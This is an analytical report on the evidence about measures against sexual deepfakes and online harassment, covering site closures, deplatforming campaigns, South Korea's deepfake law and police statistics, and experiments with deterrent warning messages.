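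The size of the increases is another reason for doubt. From its opening to late 2023, MrDeepFakes received about 86,000 videos and forum posts, or about 290 a week. The increases on the three sites add up to more than 4,100 a week. Activity on MrDeepFakes had surely grown by 2025, and some people who had only watched may have begun to make requests after it closed. Even so, migration from one site would have to generate an extraordinary amount of activity to account for most of the combined increase.

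Better tools are a strong alternative explanation. The blend accounts for growth across a whole site but not for growth in AI material alone, and image and video generators were improving quickly in 2025. Civitai also banned models of real people that May, which may have sent some of its users elsewhere to ask for pictures. The vote and the closure were a week apart, so weekly counts cannot separate their effects.

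In the terms of the weighted displacement quotient, the study also estimates only how much activity rose in the surrounding area, not how much it fell in the treated area. Without MrDeepFakes' own numbers for the spring of 2025, nobody can tell whether total activity rose or fell. New posts are also only part of the harm. The closure took down tens of thousands of existing videos, half of which had more than 14,000 views each. Copies certainly survive, but the women depicted in those videos no longer appear in the best-known collection on the web.

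Several kinds of data could settle more of this. A count of AI pornography that shows only invented people would make a much better comparison, because better tools should increase it, but a law against abusing real people or the closure of a site that specialised in them should not. Researchers could look for MrDeepFakes usernames among the new accounts on other sites, or for links that its members posted as they left. Counting the people depicted for the first time each week would measure the harm better than counting posts. Users of the 4chan board were requesting Photoshop fakes before AI tools existed, so its archive may help show what AI added and how fast requests grew as the tools improved.

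### What companies did to Kiwi Farms

Researchers have a better record of the disrupted forum itself in the case of Kiwi Farms, because they had been collecting its posts for years. Its members compile material about people they dislike, including feminists and transgender, disabled and autistic people. They publish home addresses and contact victims' families and employers. Campaigners have documented the suicides of three victims.

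*No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) draws on 10.1 million posts from the first ten years of Kiwi Farms. Google's advertising service, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal dropped the forum in 2016, which may have cost its owner money but did not reduce its members' activity. In August 2022 a swatting call by a member sent armed police to the home of a Canadian transgender activist. On 22 August she began a Twitter campaign to persuade technology companies to stop serving the forum.

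| Date in 2022 | What companies did | What happened to the forum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Cloudflare, which protected the forum from attacks that flood a site with traffic, withdrew | Activity fell by about 20%, while web searches for the forum rose sevenfold |
| 5 to 15 September | Two replacement protection firms withdrew in turn, along with a registry and others | It moved from one web address to another, and went down completely by 18 September |
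| 27 September | | It came back |
| 23 October | Zayo, one of the largest network operators, and several others refused to carry its traffic | It went down for another week |
| 30 October | | It came back with about half its earlier posts and active users |

By 22 October, before the second blackout, visits to the forum had fallen to about half their earlier level. While the forum was down, members had gone to its Telegram channels, where the owner directed them, and they returned when it reopened. Vu and colleagues saw no significant shift to the main rival forum. This resembles the familiarity decay that criminologists expect of displaced street offenders, who tend to move to the nearest place they know.

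The researchers also divided members into a core (the 9% who had written 80% of the posts) and casual users. They report that about half of the core and 87% of the casual users left. The second figure is misleading because the 52,430 casual users include everyone in that group who had posted since 2013, so many must have left years before Cloudflare acted. The halving of daily activity is much sounder evidence, because the researchers compared the months just before and just after.

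Nearly 1,500 apparent newcomers arrived during the disruption. Their posts scored two to two and a half times higher than before on an automatic measure of toxicity, or abusive language, for about two weeks and then fell back. Older members' scores rose for only a few days. If half the posts remained, the average post would have had to become twice as harmful to cancel the gain. Judging by these scores, it probably wasn't that harmful for long.

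Vu and colleagues nonetheless called the campaign a failure by its own standard, since it had set out to remove the forum. They blamed the skill and persistence of the owner, who built his own defences. They also thought the campaigners had lost interest after a few weeks, because tweets under the campaign's hashtag almost stopped. After the study period the forum had more interruptions and spent part of 2023 mainly on the dark web, which people can reach only with special software. The researchers write that at some point its activity recovered to the level "before the interruption", but do not make clear which interruption they mean.

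Fong-Jones (2023) replied for the campaigners in *Reverse engineering hate*. After the tweets stopped, twelve volunteers kept working in private, for a total of 16 months. They wrote to companies one at a time, moved up the chain whenever one refused, and sued as a last resort. They persuaded 42 providers to drop the forum and spent about £100,000 on litigation. Fong-Jones argued that four months was too short a time to judge such a campaign, and that some "new" users were probably old ones who had lost their passwords.

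The objection about timing is good, and it shows that tweets were a poor measure of the campaigners' effort. The objection about passwords is harder to settle. Vu and colleagues looked for returning members by searching for similar, unusual usernames and found that only about 5% of new names matched, but this search would miss a member who chose an entirely new name. Fong-Jones counted the providers who left but gave no figures for posts, visits or victims. Neither side measured how often members harassed people, which was what the campaign was trying to stop.

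### Bans within a larger platform

Reddit's bans are usually cited as the success story. In 2015 it closed several forums devoted to racism and to mocking fat people. Two independent studies found that members who stayed on Reddit used far less hate speech afterwards, according to Jhaver, Boylston and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Deplatforming as a Moderation Strategy on Twitter*. Jhaver and colleagues examined Twitter's bans on three influencers who promoted harassment or conspiracy theories. In the six months after each ban, posts that mentioned the banned man fell by 92% on average, and his supporters posted about 13% less.

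These results cover only the platform that imposed the ban, so they leave out people who left Reddit or Twitter, who may well have been the most committed. Part of the 92% follows almost automatically, because a banned account posts nothing new for others to reply to.

Vu and colleagues summarise several later studies that followed communities to other sites, with less encouraging results. After Reddit banned r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, the members who moved to their own website posted less but wrote in more toxic and radical terms. Users banned from Twitter and Reddit also became more toxic on a less moderated network. When a site that hosted followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory shut down, about half of them moved to another.

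The two sets of findings are compatible. A ban can reduce the number of people involved and improve the site they leave, while making those who stay involved worse. That remaining group matters a great deal for harassment, because a few determined people can make someone's life miserable. But a smaller group also has fewer chances to recruit, and someone who might have joined out of curiosity may never come across it.

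### Police action against paid attacks

Anyone can buy a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic until it fails, for as little as $10. In 2018 and 2022, the FBI closed groups of sites that sell these attacks. According to Vu and colleagues, the closures cut the number of attacks significantly, but the market recovered rapidly.

The quick recovery is unsurprising, because customers of such sites have no attachment to a particular seller or to one another, and the sellers want their income back. The closures may still have been worthwhile, since halving attacks for ten weeks prevents about as many as cutting them by a tenth for a year. But the police would have to repeat the closures, and the benefit each time depends on how long sellers take to rebuild.

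Sellers of sexual services reacted in much the same way to an American law in 2018. Two large advertising sites closed within weeks of Congress passing it, but Zeng, Danaher and Smith, cited by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, found that adverts and visitors had increased on foreign sites within months. Those advertisers earned a living from the trade, which made them about as persistent as displacement theory would predict.

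### When closing a forum lowers the total

Most members of a banned Reddit forum had other reasons to be on Reddit. They could keep their accounts, other forums and friends there by behaving better, and many apparently did. A member of a site devoted to a single kind of abuse loses nothing else when it closes, so he has less reason to stop and more reason to look for a replacement. A ban is therefore more likely to reduce abuse when the abusers were a small part of a larger community.

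Whether a closure lasts also depends on the operator. The owner of Kiwi Farms had copies of everything and was determined to continue, so when a company withdrew its services, he lost time and his members lost access for a few days or weeks. MrDeepFakes shut down after losing its data. Vu and colleagues argue that closures work better when the authorities can arrest or otherwise stop the person who maintains a site, and they give the drug market Silk Road as an example. But they also note that after the FBI shut down Silk Road, the online drug trade broke up into several smaller markets.

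MrDeepFakes' sellers were probably in a similar position. About a quarter of the videos that had descriptions gave contact details or invited private messages, so a seller could keep in touch with old customers after the closure. Beginners lost more, since accounts less than 45 days old had started nearly 40% of the technical question threads, and four in five threads received an answer. People who would have learned from those answers might now give up or never start. That would gradually reduce the number of new makers over the following years, so a study that ended in September 2025 would have missed most of the effect.

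There is some evidence that friction of this kind put people off. In May 2022 Google banned the use of its free cloud computing service to train deepfake models. Members of MrDeepFakes soon shared ways around the ban, but Han and colleagues judged from the forum's discussions, which they describe as anecdotal evidence, that such changes raised the cost considerably and might turn away the less skilled or less wealthy. This friction also deters fewer people as the software improves, because people can use a nudify app without lessons. Closing a technical forum in 2018 took away help that beginners could hardly do without, but by 2025 many could manage alone.

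Laws may affect the people who make deepfakes as well as the sites that host them. A MrDeepFakes staff member wrote in 2024 that if deepfakes were banned, "I could finally do something else with my life". This is one person's forum remark, and Han and colleagues paraphrased their quotations to protect the writers, but it suggests that a ban or a closure may give some committed makers a convenient moment to stop.

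American authorities have since moved from pressuring providers to seizing web addresses. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized addresses that published fake nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). In September, Manhattan prosecutors used a court order to seize the addresses of twelve sites that showed about 1,200 people (Manhattan District Attorney's Office, *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). The case began with one woman's complaint, and the prosecutors had charged nobody when they announced the case (Lane, *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites*, 2026). The district attorney, Alvin Bragg, said that many more sites remained and that the companies hosting the material were a good place to start.

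Seizing several sites' addresses on the same day makes the nearest substitute harder to find than it was when MrDeepFakes closed alone, but it does not by itself remove the files or stop the operators from opening new sites under other names. Seizure also offers researchers data they lacked in 2025, because whoever controls a seized address can count how many people still try to visit it, how many come back, and how soon they stop.

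## South Korea's wider criminal law and mass arrests

South Korean police arrested 1,438 people in one year for making, selling, keeping or viewing sexual deepfakes. These arrests target individuals directly, whereas seizing a site's address does not punish its users. If a greater risk of punishment reduces this kind of abuse, the effect should be visible in South Korea.

### The Telegram scandal and the new law

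In 2024 South Koreans learned that members of Telegram chat rooms were sharing AI-made sexual images of women they knew, including classmates, colleagues and relatives. Some of the source photographs came from the victims' social media accounts, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea’s women web sleuths fight AI deepfake porn* (2026). The Korea Times' *More Koreans fall victim to deepfake sex crimes* (2024) describes a list of hundreds of schools that someone posted on X in August. Gong (2024), in *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes*, lists students of all ages, teachers, soldiers and journalists among the targets.

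The abuse began well before the scandal. 설 reports in *Police crack down on teen deepfake crimes* that police in Incheon arrested 15 people over Telegram channels that had distributed about 270 deepfake videos between November 2022 and August 2024. The channels named the victims and their universities.

Police began a special crackdown on 28 August 2024, and parliament changed the law that autumn. Until then, prosecutors had to prove that someone who made a sexual deepfake intended to distribute it. The new law dropped that requirement and made it a crime to possess or view such images. Creators now face up to seven years in prison, and people who possess the images up to three. Since June 2025 police have also been able to work undercover in cases with adult victims, which they could previously do only in cases involving minors.

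These measures affect several terms of the inequality at once. Longer sentences raise *S*, while undercover work and dropping the need to prove intent both raise *p*. The possession offence may also lower *G*, since a man who wants an audience now has to find people willing to break the law by looking. The measures came within about ten months of one another, amid heavy publicity, so national figures cannot be used to separate their effects.

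### What the police counted

The table brings together the main police figures. Some of its periods overlap, so the rows cannot be added up.

| Period | Reports or offences | Per day | Arrests | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 180 | 0.5 | | |
| January–July 2024 | 297 | 1.4 | | |
| 1 January–27 August 2024 | 445 | 1.85 | 267 | 1.1 |
| 28 August–25 September 2024 | 367 | 12.66 | 120 | 4.1 |
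| 28 August 2024–31 March 2025 | | | 963 | 4.5 |
| November 2024–October 2025 | 1,827 | 5.0 | 1,438 | 3.9 |
| January–October 2025 | 1,603 | 5.3 | | |
| January–July 2026 | | | 419 | 2.0 |
| January–October 2026 | 1,176 | 3.9 | | |

The jump from 1.85 to 12.66 reports a day, given in The Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Reported at an Average of 12.66 Cases per Day*, overstates the crackdown's effect. If the 445 cases up to 27 August include the 297 up to the end of July, police received 148 reports in the first 27 days of August, or about 5.5 a day. Reports had therefore roughly quadrupled from their January–July rate before the crackdown began, probably because of the scandal.

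Recorded offences also kept rising after the new law took effect. Police recorded 1,827 offences in the full crackdown year, 1,603 of them from January to October 2025, which leaves 224 for November and December 2024, or 3.7 a day. The rate rose to 5.3 a day in 2025 and fell to 3.9 in 2026. Police credit this 26% fall to tougher punishment and the government's wider response, according to 김 (2026), *아동 성착취물 2000개가 PC 안에…경찰, 사이버성폭력 사범 3430명 무더기 검거*, a newspaper account of the latest results. Even after the fall, the daily rate was nearly three times that of early 2024.

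Several published counts seem to contradict these. The most common one for the 2024–25 crackdown is 1,553 offences, but Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025) explains that this covers only offences under the main sexual crimes law. The figure of 1,827 also includes deepfakes of minors, which fall under child protection law. The Korea Herald reported that police counted deepfakes of minors in both categories, but the gap of 274 suggests that they counted many of them only under child protection law.

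The same distinction probably explains why, in their 2026 results, police reported 1,168 deepfake offences for the whole crackdown from November 2025 to October 2026, but 1,176 for its last ten months. The larger number must come from the wider count.

*Deepfake, other digital sex crimes by South Korean teens nearly double* (Yoon, 2025) gives 548 cases for 2024, but police had already received 964 reports by that October (*Police apprehend 506 suspects over deepfake sex crimes this year*, The Korea Times, 2024). The 548 is probably the number of teenage suspects for the year, since Yoon's article is about crimes by teenagers and police had arrested 324 teenagers by late September. Speakers at a legal forum compared 565 "cases" in 2024 with 32 in 2020. The 565 figure is also too low to be a count of reports, and may come from a narrower legal category.

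On 13 August, the National Office of Investigation, the police's detective branch, published the figure of 419 arrests for January to July 2026. 조 (2026), in *경찰, '딥페이크 탐지' 기술 활용 419명 검거·17명 구속*, describes the 419 both as people arrested for deepfake crimes and as people arrested with the help of detection software. If they are all the deepfake arrests of those months, the daily rate had halved since the previous crackdown. If they are only the arrests in which the software helped, the figure is not comparable with that of the previous crackdown.

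### Why recorded crime cannot show deterrence

Police figures include a crime only if someone discovers it, reports it and persuades an officer to record it. All three became more likely in 2024. Women who had known about a fake for a year had a new reason to come forward, and pupils who saw the list of schools searched for pictures of themselves.

In the following invented example, the police receive the same number of reports whether offending halves or stays the same.

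| | Before | First year of crackdown | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| If offending stays the same: fakes made | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that someone reports | 2% | 16% | 12% |
| If offending halves: fakes made | 10,000 | 8,000 | 5,000 |
| Share that someone reports | 2% | 20% | 24% |
| Reports, in either case | 200 | 1,600 | 1,200 |

The last row roughly matches the pattern of the real figures, so neither the rise in 2024 and 2025 nor the fall in 2026 proves whether the law worked. Publicity faded after the scandal, and some victims may have stopped reporting because an earlier complaint had achieved nothing.

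Arrests depend even more on what the police choose to do. In one recent case, a man in his twenties had advertised on social media since 2023 that he would turn pictures of people's acquaintances into sexual deepfakes. Police arrested him and 112 men who had sent him photographs and bought the results. This one investigation produced about as many arrests as police made in the first month of the 2024 crackdown. New offences also increase arrests, and police told The Korea Herald that the wider law accounted for part of the increase.

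Police also ran 377 undercover operations against online sexual crime of all kinds in the six months from mid-November 2025, up 246% on a year earlier, according to *성착취물 유포·시청 등 1506명 검거…위장수사 246% 늘었다* (장, 2026). By the end of October 2026 they had run 879 and arrested 877 people through them, about a quarter of all arrests in that crackdown. These operations may also deter people the police never meet, because a buyer on Telegram can't tell whether the seller is an officer.

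The chance of arrest has risen, at least for offenders whose victims go to the police. In the 2024–25 crackdown, police solved 1,462 of the 1,827 recorded deepfake offences, or 80%. But offenders are probably much more likely to avoid arrest because nobody finds or reports the image than because police fail to solve a reported case. The earlier ten-country survey found that 2.2% of adults knew that someone had made intimate images of them without consent. Among South Korea's roughly 44 million adults, that rate would mean close to a million victims over the years. Even if the real number were a tenth of that, most offenders would never have appeared in a police file.

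One arrest shows that the threat of punishment may do little to deter someone who thinks he will not be caught. In September 2026, after an undercover investigation, police arrested a serving officer from a Seoul station who is accused of making more than 400 sexual deepfakes of people he knew. Jung (2026), in *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes*, reports that he had allegedly carried on for more than two years while in the force, through the scandal, the new law and both crackdowns. He presumably knew the penalties better than most people. Prosecutors had earlier let him off without a charge over a similar offence, according to 이데일리's *지인들 알몸 합성해 뿌린 '그놈'…잡고 보니 동대문서 경찰* (2026).

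### Did offenders turn to other crimes?

In the 2026 results, deepfake offences fell, but the total for online sexual crime hardly moved. Neither the police nor their critics seem to have emphasised this.

| Recorded offences | Crackdown ending October 2025 | Crackdown ending October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes (narrower count) | 1,553 | 1,168 |
| Sexual exploitation material of minors | 1,513 | 1,314 |
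| Illegal filming | 857 | 1,115 |
| Other illegal sexual videos | 490 | 814 |
| Total | 4,413 | 4,411 |

The first two categories fell by a combined 584, and the last two rose by 582. Critics who stress motive would expect something like this, with men who stop making fakes going back to hidden cameras and real images.

However, I would not expect such a close match if displacement were the cause, and the categories are poor substitutes for one another. A pupil who faked a picture of a classmate from her profile would have to get a camera near her to film her instead. The rise in illegal videos more likely reflects police work, because this crackdown concentrated on sites that distribute them and undercover officers could now pursue cases with adult victims. Police arrested 38 people who ran such sites and disabled about 70 of them.

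### Counts from outside the police

The state media regulator, the Korea Communications Standards Commission, reviews sexual deepfakes that people want taken down or blocked. The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026) gives the commission's totals.

| Year | Deepfake videos sent for review | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,913 | 159 |
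| 2022 | 3,574 | 298 |
| 2023 | 7,187 | 599 |
| 2024 | 23,109 | 1,926 |
| 2025 | 15,808 | 1,317 |
| 2026, to August | 17,378 | 2,172 |

The regulator's monthly average number of reviews rose by 65% in 2026, while police recorded 26% fewer offences. In 2025, reviews had fallen by about a third, while police recorded more offences than in 2024.

Both counts could be right, since police count offences and the regulator counts videos. If many schoolboys who had each made one picture stopped, while a few determined people posted thousands of deepfakes on foreign sites, offences would fall and videos would rise. The police officer accused in September had about 2,600 deepfakes, more than the regulator reviewed in all of 2021.

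The rise in reviews may also be partly a result of enforcement, because the regulator depends on other people to find the videos and they have become better at it. Police more than doubled their undercover work, and in the first half of the 2026 crackdown their deletion requests and referrals of victims rose by 49%. Even so, it would be hard to argue from these figures that fewer sexual deepfakes are circulating than a year ago.

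The figures up to 2023 are a better test of the claim that AI adds little, because they predate the scandal, the crackdown and the new law. Reviews nearly quadrupled between 2021 and 2023. More active monitoring could explain some of that growth, but the growth also coincided with the arrival of tools that needed only a photograph.

The National Center for Digital Sexual Crime Response, a support service founded by the government, removed 318,000 videos and photographs for 10,600 people in 2025, about 30 per person. Victims aged 19 or under who sought its help rose from 111 in 2018 to 3,052 in 2025, according to Jung (2026), in *Digital sex crimes against minors in Korea rise nearly 30-fold*. The centre opened in 2018, so much of the early growth must come from people learning that it existed. Its published totals combine deepfakes with hidden-camera footage and real intimate images, so they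 are a poor guide to deepfakes alone.

Japan offers a rough comparison. Police there counted more than twice as many cases of AI-made sexual deepfakes of children in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Child sexual deepfakes more than double in Japan in 1st half* (2026). People in both countries can use much the same tools, so the fall in South Korea may be partly due to its government's actions. But victims in Japan may only now be starting to come forward, as they were in South Korea in 2024, and the Japanese figure covers only children.

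I think the crackdown probably deterred some casual offenders, but nobody can say how many. An annual victim survey using the same questions and a random sample would do more to settle this than another year of arrest figures.

### Teenage offenders and their schools

Of the 963 people arrested in the first seven months of the crackdown, 669 were teenagers, and 72 of those were below the age of criminal responsibility. *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (Moon, 2025) describes a 15-year-old who ran deepfake channels on Telegram.

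Teenagers' share of deepfake suspects has fallen. They made up 84% in the first nine months of 2024, 69% from August 2024 to March 2025, about 62% in the year to October 2025 and 59% in the latest crackdown, though the last figure may leave out deepfakes of minors. Teenagers may have been deterred sooner than adults. The police may also have started with schools, where the scandal began, and then turned to adult buyers and sellers.

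Longer sentences can only deter people who know about them. Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team in the Seoul police, told an Amnesty International forum in August 2026 that many young suspects said they had not realised what they did was a serious offence, and had treated the images as entertainment among friends (Jung (2026), in *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*). A pupil who believes this expects his friends to laugh and, at worst, his teacher to be angry. However, teenagers under arrest have a strong reason to say they didn't know.

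Others who have studied these offenders give different accounts. 백 and 박 (2025), in *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제*, a report for a provincial women's foundation, find a spreading "배덕 문화", roughly a culture of enjoying what is forbidden, in offenders' motives. Speakers at the legal forum in November 2026 wanted to correct the belief that a fake image harms nobody, according to 이데일리's *가짜라 피해 없다?…"딥페이크 재범 방지, 인지왜곡 바로잡아야"* (2026). The difference matters because a lesson on the law might be enough for a boy who doesn't know it, but could make the act more attractive to one who enjoys breaking rules.

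Schools are well placed to act as guardians because many of the chat rooms formed around them. The people in such a room know the girl in the picture, so everyone who sees it is also a possible witness. A teacher who hears about an image can call in parents the same day, so the offender can face informal consequences long before a court could act. For children too young to be convicted, most of the consequences come from school and family anyway.

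The possession offence should discourage people from joining these rooms, but it may also discourage members from reporting what they saw there. A boy who receives a fake of a classmate and wants to show a teacher may worry that he is confessing to a crime. A school that wants such reports would need to be able to assure pupils that they won't get into trouble for receiving an image and bringing it in.

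Police officers assigned to schools already visit classes. After each of the last two crackdowns, the police promised more prevention lessons and online material without citing any evaluation of the earlier lessons. Officials could test the lessons without much difficulty by randomly assigning 100 schools to get visits in spring and another 100 in autumn. Between the two rounds, they could ask pupils anonymously whether anyone had faked a picture of them or shown them a faked picture. Police reports would be the wrong measure, because a good lesson should lead more victims to report.

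### What women's organisations and police say is missing

Women's groups drove much of the official response. The support centre opened in a year when tens of thousands of women protested against hidden cameras, and in August 2024 protesters held signs calling the state an accomplice in deepfake crime. Kim Yeo-jin, who heads the non-profit Korea Cyber Sexual Violence Response Center, told AFP that removals will never be enough without more gender equality and better teaching about it in schools. Her argument is a practical version of the feminist criticism of opportunity theory. In the inequality, she wants to lower *G*, which the crackdown affects only through the audience.

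The existing services are still useful. The state centre's removal staff could not reach the encrypted apps where harassers shared deepfakes of a 33-year-old woman in the military, but she told AFP that the centre helped her through the legal process and paid towards the trauma diagnosis she needed as evidence.

Police and regulators mostly ask for more power over foreign companies. Police sent foreign messaging services and platforms 26,697 requests for data and got answers to about 58%. Kim Byung-joon of the media regulator told the Amnesty forum that foreign sites rarely remove material when asked. The regulator can then only have South Korean internet providers block the page, which stays up for everyone else. 서울신문's *“디지털 성착취, 사전대응 필요”…AI시대 ‘패러다임 변화’ 목소리* (2026) reports calls at the same forum to stop images before they spread.

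Cho wants South Korea to open dedicated liaison offices in the countries where the big platforms are based and to join the Budapest Convention, a treaty under which countries help one another investigate cybercrime. The Council of Europe invited South Korea to join in 2023, but it has not yet done so. Membership would help mainly with platforms based in other member countries.

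## Warnings shown before an offence

Many of the young suspects in South Korea told police they had not realised how serious their offence was. They could have learned this from a message on the screen just before they made the image. Showing one would cost the company that runs the tool almost nothing and would not depend on a victim coming forward.

Opportunity theorists expect these warnings to stop hesitant people. Someone who has just read that an act is a crime can't easily tell himself it's a harmless joke. The warning also suggests that somebody has noticed him, which raises his estimate of *p* in the inequality even if the real chance of being caught stays the same. Both changes are small, so they should matter only to people whose expected gain is barely above their threshold. The pupil who had no plan the day before may be one of them, but a man who sells fakes or wants revenge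 probably isn't.

Most of the evidence comes from efforts to prevent online child sexual abuse. In *Prevention, disruption and deterrence of online child sexual exploitation and abuse*, Quayle (2020) also argued for changing the setting.

### Experiments with a decoy website

Jeremy Prichard, a law professor at the University of Tasmania, and his colleagues ran a working fitness website with fake advertisements for pornography on it. Most visitors came through social media advertising aimed at young Australian men, and none knew they were in a study. The researchers randomly sent people who clicked on a fake advertisement either straight to the entrance page of a fake pornography site or to a full-screen warning first. They then counted how many clicked "enter", which led only to a maintenance notice.

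*Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021) used "barely legal" pornography as bait, as a lawful stand-in for child abuse material. *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) came closer to image abuse by offering free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) returned to the "barely legal" bait and tested messages that offered help.

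| Bait | Warning | People | Share who went on |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Barely legal" pornography (2021 paper) | None | 100 | 73% |
| | Harm to viewers or to the women shown | 139, in two groups | 62% at most |
| | Police can trace internet addresses | 81 | About 51% |
| | The material may be illegal | 99 | 48% |
| Pornography in return for a picture (2022 paper) | None | 102 | 60% |
| | Sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime | 177 | 43% |
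| | The same, with a cartoon of an arrest | 249 | 38% |
| "Barely legal" pornography (2024 paper) | None | 100 | About three quarters |
| | Deterrent message with a picture | 117 | 35% |
| | Offer of help | 120 | About 40% |
| | Offer of help with a picture | 137 | 47% |

Messages about the law, the police or sources of help reduced the share of people who went on after the warning by 17 to about 40 percentage points. Messages about harm had smaller effects, which could have been due to chance. Pictures and animation made no reliable difference.

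In the picture-sharing experiment, 55% of the men who saw the plain text warning continued to the entrance page, and 78% of those clicked "enter". Among men who reached the same page without a warning, 64% clicked "enter". One would expect this difference if the warning had deterred the less motivated men.

Some of the effect may have come from the interruption itself, because only the warned men had to get past an extra page. Showing the control group a neutral notice would have made the comparison fairer. The true effect of the plain text warning in the picture-sharing experiment is also uncertain, and could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 29 points.

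The 2021 and 2024 papers may not be independent. Both had a control group of 100, and the odds ratios in the later paper imply that 73% of its control group went on, the same share as in the earlier one. If the two papers share a control group, a chance result in those 100 men would have distorted the results of both.

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of evaluated programmes, gives the warnings its top rating, "Effective", based on the 2021 and 2022 papers. Its review of the 2021 paper focused on only the most effective of the four messages. The rating is based on clicks, and nobody uploaded a picture in the experiment. Some of the men may only have wanted the free pornography. The warning also mentioned only people who look under 18. Prichard and colleagues expect a message about the abuse of adults to work better against adult image abuse, but they have not tested one.

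### Warnings on search pages

From February 2021, Pornhub showed a warning and the details of a confidential helpline to people in Britain who searched for terms associated with child abuse material. In March 2022 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) added a chatbot with prewritten answers. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) examined the warning and the chatbot up to August 2023, by which time the site had shown about 4.4 million warnings.

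In almost 82% of the 2.18 million sessions with a warning, the user triggered only one. Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, describe this as 82% of 2.8 million users, but the evaluation counted sessions, and one person can start several by using a private window or another device. Many people might also have searched only once without a warning, and the evaluators could not measure its effect because they had no data from before it began.

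They could say more about the chatbot, because the operators switched it off for four weeks.

| Month | What users saw | Share of searches that triggered a warning |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Warning only | 0.101% |
| July 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 0.080% |
| July 2023 | Warning only, with new wording | 0.088% |

If the chatbot had caused the whole fall between 2021 and 2022, removing it should have brought the share back to about 0.101%, but the share rose only about a third of the way. The rest of the fall may have happened because regular users learned that such searches found nothing, or because they left for other sites, which Scanlan and colleagues acknowledge they could not rule out.

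The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and led to 1,656 requests for information about the helpline, or roughly one request for every 1,700 appearances. Its effect faded most clearly after the first three months. When users typed to it in their own words, it handled only about half of the conversations well.

*Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers and outside academics, tested a redesign of the warning that Google shows above the results of such searches. The new warning reduced further searches for this material in the same session by 3.8 percentage points compared with the old one. This is the gain from a better message, not the full effect of showing a warning. The data came from Google's internal logs, which outsiders cannot easily check.

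Ó Ciardha and colleagues ran their experiment on a dark-web search engine that already refused to return results for such searches. From September to November 2025 the search engine rotated through nine messages, and on seven of the days it picked one at random for each search. Neutral messages led to a click on a link to an anonymous self-help programme about 12% of the time, compared with roughly 20% for the best message, which was about the harm that viewing causes to children. But the share of searches that triggered a warning did not measurably change.

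Threats of arrest were therefore not the best message on the dark web, although messages about the law did better than messages about harm on the decoy site. The two experiments measured different outcomes, since the dark-web one counted people who sought help and the decoy-site one counted people who turned back. Dark-web users also know that police can hardly trace them, so a threat of arrest does little to raise *p*.

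### Prompts before an offensive reply

Twitter tested a prompt on ordinary abuse between 26 February and 8 April 2021. When software flagged a reply in English as potentially offensive, Twitter asked the writer to review it before posting. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, who all worked for Twitter at the time, randomly assigned 219,052 users to receive the prompts or not (*Reconsidering Tweets*, 2021).

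People sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, edited 22% and deleted 9%. In a sample of the edits, 37% made the reply milder, 3% made it worse, and many others only replaced letters in a swear word with asterisks. People therefore deleted or toned down about 17% of prompted replies. During the trial, users who got prompts sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, 6.4% fewer than the 6.20 sent by users who did not. They did not send fewer replies overall, so the prompts did not seem to discourage them from taking part.

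The prompts also had some effect on repeat behaviour. In the prompted group, 4.3% fewer people wrote a second reply offensive enough for a prompt, and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth. Katsaros and colleagues also give a figure of 20% for frequent offenders, but their counts support 12.9%. Frequent offenders were as likely as anyone else to delete or edit their reply at the first prompt. Everyone became more likely to send the reply unchanged with each further prompt. The trial ran for six weeks, so it can't show whether any benefit lasted.

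The trial ended about 18 months before Elon Musk bought Twitter, so it provides evidence about prompts but little about X today. Later trials on other platforms have mostly tested different measures and had less success.

| Trial | What people experienced | When | Effect on abusive behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2021 | A request to reconsider a reply | Just before sending | 6.4% fewer offensive replies |
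| Simulated news feed, published 2024 | One of seven messages, such as a reminder of social norms | On entering the site | None significant |
| Reddit, 2023–24 | A conversation with an AI chatbot | After moderators removed a comment | None significant in the next month |
| Nextdoor, 2022 and 2023–24 | Offensive posts or comments hidden from their own view | While reading | None significant |

Celadin (2024) ran a simulated feed with 4,081 people. In *Taming Toxic Talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) recruited 893 Reddit users whose toxic comments had been removed. About a fifth of the chatbot conversations they read closely included some self-reflection. People with a more hostile history were less likely to have a good conversation, so the chatbot may have been reaching those least likely to offend again.

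The measures differ in too many ways to compare directly, but the one that worked was the only one that reached people as they were about to act. This fits Clarke's point that a message belongs where people decide whether to break a rule.

Nextdoor is a social network for neighbours, who join under their real names. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, report two trials on Nextdoor with 100,000 users each. The first filter acted after someone reported a comment and cut views of offensive comments by only 12%. The second scored posts as soon as they appeared and cut views of offensive ones by 95%. Neither filter reduced the amount of offensive material users wrote or led them to visit or take part more.

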